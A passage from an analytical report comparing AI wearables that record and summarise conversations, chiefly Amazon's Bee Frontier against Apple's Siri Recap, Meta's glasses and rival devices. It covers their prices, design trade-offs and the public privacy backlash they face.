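Apple announced two listening features for the Apple Watch in September 2026. Live Rewind shows a transcript of the last 15 seconds of speech when the wearer double-presses the watch's crown. Siri Recap, the closer match to Bee, listens at times or places the wearer chooses and summarises the conversations it hears. Both require a Series 12 or Ultra 4.

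Reports conflict on whether Apple has released the new Apple Watch features to everyone. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on 5 December that Apple had released them. But Cox (2026), who had tested a beta version, wrote on 2 December in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* that Apple was "about to launch" them. In late November, Apple still promised a beta "later this year" on its support page. The features were therefore probably still in testing in early December.

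Siri Recap works in four steps, according to Apple and Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026):

1. A small AI model on the watch checks whether the sound is a conversation that the wearer is taking part in.
2. If so, the watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the wearer's iPhone, which transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length.
3. The iPhone sends the condensed text to Apple's protected servers, which filter out some sensitive information and write a summary.
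4. The summary appears in the Siri app. Wearers can have summaries deleted after up to seven days, except for those they save.

Bee sends audio to its servers, while Apple sends neither the audio nor the full transcript. Apple's approach means that Siri Recap stops working when the iPhone is out of reach. Apple also sets undisclosed daily limits on features that use its servers, including Siri Recap, so a talkative wearer might reach the limit before the day ends.

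Apple has not announced its other rumoured AI wearable, AirPods with cameras. *Apple's camera-equipped AirPods could launch alongside the foldable iPhone* (McNeal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Apple planned to release them in late 2027, after trouble with its AI ruled out 2026. In August, Apple accidentally left a demonstration video in a macOS update. It shows a man holding up a book so that its title is visible to the AirPods' cameras, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Camera-Equipped AirPods*. The cameras would let Siri answer questions about the wearer's surroundings but could not save photos or videos, according to *Apple’s camera-equipped AirPods just leaked* (Chethan Rao, 2026). Free Press Journal's *Apple's Camera-Equipped AirPods May Not Launch Until 2027* mentions two models with low-resolution cameras. None of these reports describes a feature that summarises conversations,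 so the AirPods would not replace Bee unless Apple added one.

### Google and Samsung

Google and Samsung have built session recording into their phones. The Recorder app on Google's Pixel phones transcribes speech and labels the speakers. Call Notes, which Google introduced in 2024, notifies everyone on a call that it is being recorded and writes a summary afterwards. Samsung's Galaxy phones can also transcribe and summarise recordings. These features compete more with Eclipse than with Frontier, because they record one conversation at a time.

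The two companies are also working together on glasses that use Gemini, Google's AI assistant. In December 2025, Google said the first pairs would arrive in 2026. Like Meta's glasses, they are more like general assistants than conversation recorders.

The table shows how the main products stood in early December 2026. A dash marks an unknown price.

| Product | Status | Price | What it captures | How it answers |
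|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee Frontier | On sale | $74.99 | Speech, all day | In the app |
| Meta Muse Charm | Just launched | $299 | Speech and images, on request | By voice and on its screen |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | On sale | $379 at 2025 launch | Speech, photos and video, on request | By voice |
| OpenAI's speaker | Reported for 2027 | $300 to $400, reportedly | Speech and images | By voice |
| Apple's Siri Recap | In beta | Needs a new Apple Watch | Speech, on a schedule | In the Siri app |
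| AirPods with cameras | Reported for 2027 | — | Images of the surroundings | By voice |

### What each company already controls

Apple and Google have the clearest advantage over Amazon because they control the two main phone operating systems, and so decide what Bee's app can do.

Like Amazon, Meta and OpenAI have no phone operating system of their own. They are building devices that don't need a phone, which adds to the cost. The Muse Charm has its own screen and mobile connection and costs four times as much as Frontier. Amazon kept Frontier's price low by leaving those parts out, so Bee remains more dependent on Apple and Google.

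These companies all have popular assistants, but they measure popularity differently. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and Google reported more than 750 million monthly users of its Gemini app around the same time. Amazon counts devices instead of users, and has more than 600 million that work with Alexa. Many of these are speakers that stay at home, while people carry ChatGPT and Gemini on their phones, so Alexa is a weaker asset for a wearable.

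Meta's distinctive asset is its social networks. Bee has to infer from the conversation that Maya's friend is called Tom, whereas Meta could guess his name from her WhatsApp or Instagram contacts and might also know that he and Priya are friends. It is unclear whether the Muse Charm uses such information. Using it would make the device's notes more accurate, but many people would find this more disturbing than Bee's product recommendations.

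OpenAI and Google also develop some of the strongest AI models. Apple depends partly on Google's models. Wikipedia's *Apple Intelligence* describes a January 2026 deal under which Apple's next models would incorporate Gemini. Amazon develops its own models and has invested heavily in Anthropic, but Bee can use only models it can run on its protected servers.

Siegler expects strong competition if the AI companies try Bee's format, and wonders how good a wristband from Anthropic or OpenAI would be. A better model might not help a device like Bee much with short conversations. Many of the mistakes that reviewers report come from the microphone picking up a television or the software confusing two speakers, and a stronger model could only partly correct those. It would help more with finding patterns across months of transcripts.

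Amazon's advantages are its online store, its servers and its willingness to sell a simple device for $74.99. Apple could match Amazon's servers and has a stronger reputation for privacy, but it rarely sells hardware that cheaply.

| Company | Phone system | Assistant | Other assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None | Alexa+ | Online shop, cloud servers |
| Apple | iOS | Siri | Watches and earbuds that people already wear |
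| Google | Android | Gemini | Email, calendars, strong AI models |
| Samsung | Uses Google's Android | Bixby and Gemini | Phones, watches, home appliances |
| Meta | None | Muse and Meta AI | Social networks, smart glasses |
| OpenAI | None | ChatGPT | Strong AI models |

### Whether a watch feature could replace Bee

TechRadar's *What is Siri Recaps?* describes the feature as turning the Apple Watch into "an always-listening Amazon Bee". If that is right, owners of a compatible watch have little reason to wear a Bee as well. They already charge and wear the watch, and Apple has announced no subscription for Siri Recap. They can also save summaries indefinitely, whereas Bee Basic deletes them after 14 days.

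Apple has shipped more than 280 million watches, according to Cox, although only a small share can run the feature. Even 5% would be 14 million watches, more than four times Plaud's number of users.

However, besides the watch, the wearer needs an iPhone 16 or later, must be at least 18 and, for now, must speak English. Siri Recap is not available in China and will not initially be available in the European Union. These regional limits do not reduce its competition with Bee, which Amazon sells only in the United States, but the other requirements do. Frontier also works with Android phones, unlike the Apple Watch.

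Most people who own an older Apple Watch would have to replace it. Recent models in Apple's main line have started at $399. For that amount, someone could buy a Frontier and three years of Bee Pro:

$74.99 + (3 × $99) = $371.99

Siri Recap is therefore an expensive substitute unless the buyer was already planning to get a new watch.

Siri Recap also does less than Bee. It does not attribute words to speakers, so if Maya had worn a Series 12 in the café, she might read in its summary that someone will book a train once someone has called Priya. She would have to remember which task was hers. She would also have no transcript to check, while Bee Pro would give her one.

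Early testers were disappointed. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks that Apple's privacy safeguards made the feature less useful. AppleInsider's *Hands on* (2026), after one day of use, compared Apple's listening features to "checked boxes". Victoria Song, the Verge reviewer who had tested Bee's Pioneer, found that Siri Recap summarised TikTok videos as if they were part of her life. According to Tangermann, she attributed this to Apple's decision not to train the feature on the wearer's voice.

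Apple could change that decision. iPhones already learn their owner's voice so that other people are less likely to trigger "Hey Siri". Bee's advantage in identifying speakers therefore depends on Apple remaining cautious, and Apple could end that advantage with a software update. Each year, more people will also own a watch that can run the feature.

A separate device can still sell when a similar feature is free. Apple added call recording to iPhones in 2024, and Plaud has grown faster since. Plaud's customers wanted something that also worked in meeting rooms, and many could charge it to an employer. Bee's position is harder, because Siri Recap covers the same all-day conversations as Frontier and few employers would pay for either.

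### What a cheap single-purpose band does better

Frontier's main advantages over a watch are its price and its claimed week of battery life. The longer battery life helps only if all-day listening would drain a watch before evening, because most people charge a watch at night or while they shower, when there is little conversation to miss.

Frontier may be better than Siri Recap. Siegler was impressed that it identified his relatives and produced useful summaries, and none of the Siri Recap reviews above is as favourable. But the reviewers wore the devices in different places and had different expectations. Song tested both companies' products, but she used the older Pioneer, which also mistook entertainment for real conversation. A fairer test would be to wear Frontier on one wrist and a Series 12 on the other for several days, then compare both sets of summaries with what people said.

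Fitness bands offer some encouragement for Amazon. The Chinese company Xiaomi still sells millions of cheap bands with long battery life, more than a decade after the Apple Watch was announced. Buyers accept fewer features in return for a lower price and less charging. But those bands tell the time and count steps, so people have a reason to put them on every morning. Frontier does neither, so people will wear it only if they value its summaries enough.

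Frontier is therefore most attractive to people who need names and transcripts, and to those who don't own a recent Apple Watch, particularly Android users. Siri Recap competes less with Eclipse because it pauses when the wearer takes a call through headphones. Eclipse competes with the phone's own call recorder.

### How public unease has affected these products

Early sales of Meta's glasses grew despite harsh criticism. EssilorLuxottica sold about two million pairs between late 2023 and early 2025, and more than seven million in 2025 alone. Those figures do not cover 2026, when public opinion may have worsened. Tangermann reports that people now call the glasses "pervert glasses" because wearers can secretly film strangers. In *Audio Intelligence*, a collection of reactions to Apple's features, Tsai (2026) quotes Matt Evans of TechRadar, who mentions bans on AI wearables and abuse directed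 at people who wear Meta's glasses.

Meta's main safeguard is a light that comes on when the camera is recording. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling it for $60. Meta's range now includes Ray-Ban Meta Audio, apparently the "camera-less glasses" that Siegler has written about. They may appeal to people who want to avoid hostility, though Meta could have made them for other reasons, such as cost or weight.

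Apple met resistance before its features were available. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Smartwatch Users Have A Big Issue With Apple's New AI Listening Feature* that potential users were uneasy about a watch that listens all the time. Some critics have called the camera-equipped AirPods "PervPods", although Apple has not announced them. Apple advises wearers to consider the people around them when conversations might be private. The technology writer Glenn Fleishman, also quoted by Tsai, called the need for such a warning "the surest sign" that Apple shouldn't release the features in their current form.

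Cox's test supports the critics. In a café, his watch summarised a barista's conversations with other customers, including details Cox had not consciously heard. At home, it summarised his partner's therapy session. Apple says the feature prioritises conversations the wearer is part of, but that did not prevent either mistake. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* that Live Rewind plays a chime when the wearer uses it, but Siri Recap gives people nearby no signal.

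Apple has not withdrawn the features, and nothing suggests that the criticism delayed them, but privacy concerns did shape their design. Apple left out speaker names and full transcripts, which made Siri Recap less intrusive but also less useful. Amazon made the opposite choice with Bee, which makes the device more useful to its owner but harder to defend if the public turns against listening devices.

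Apple's entry could affect that reaction in two ways. If millions of people start using Siri Recap, a wristband that takes notes may start to seem normal. The attention could also lead schools, employers and restaurants to restrict every device that listens, including Frontier, which few of them would otherwise have noticed.
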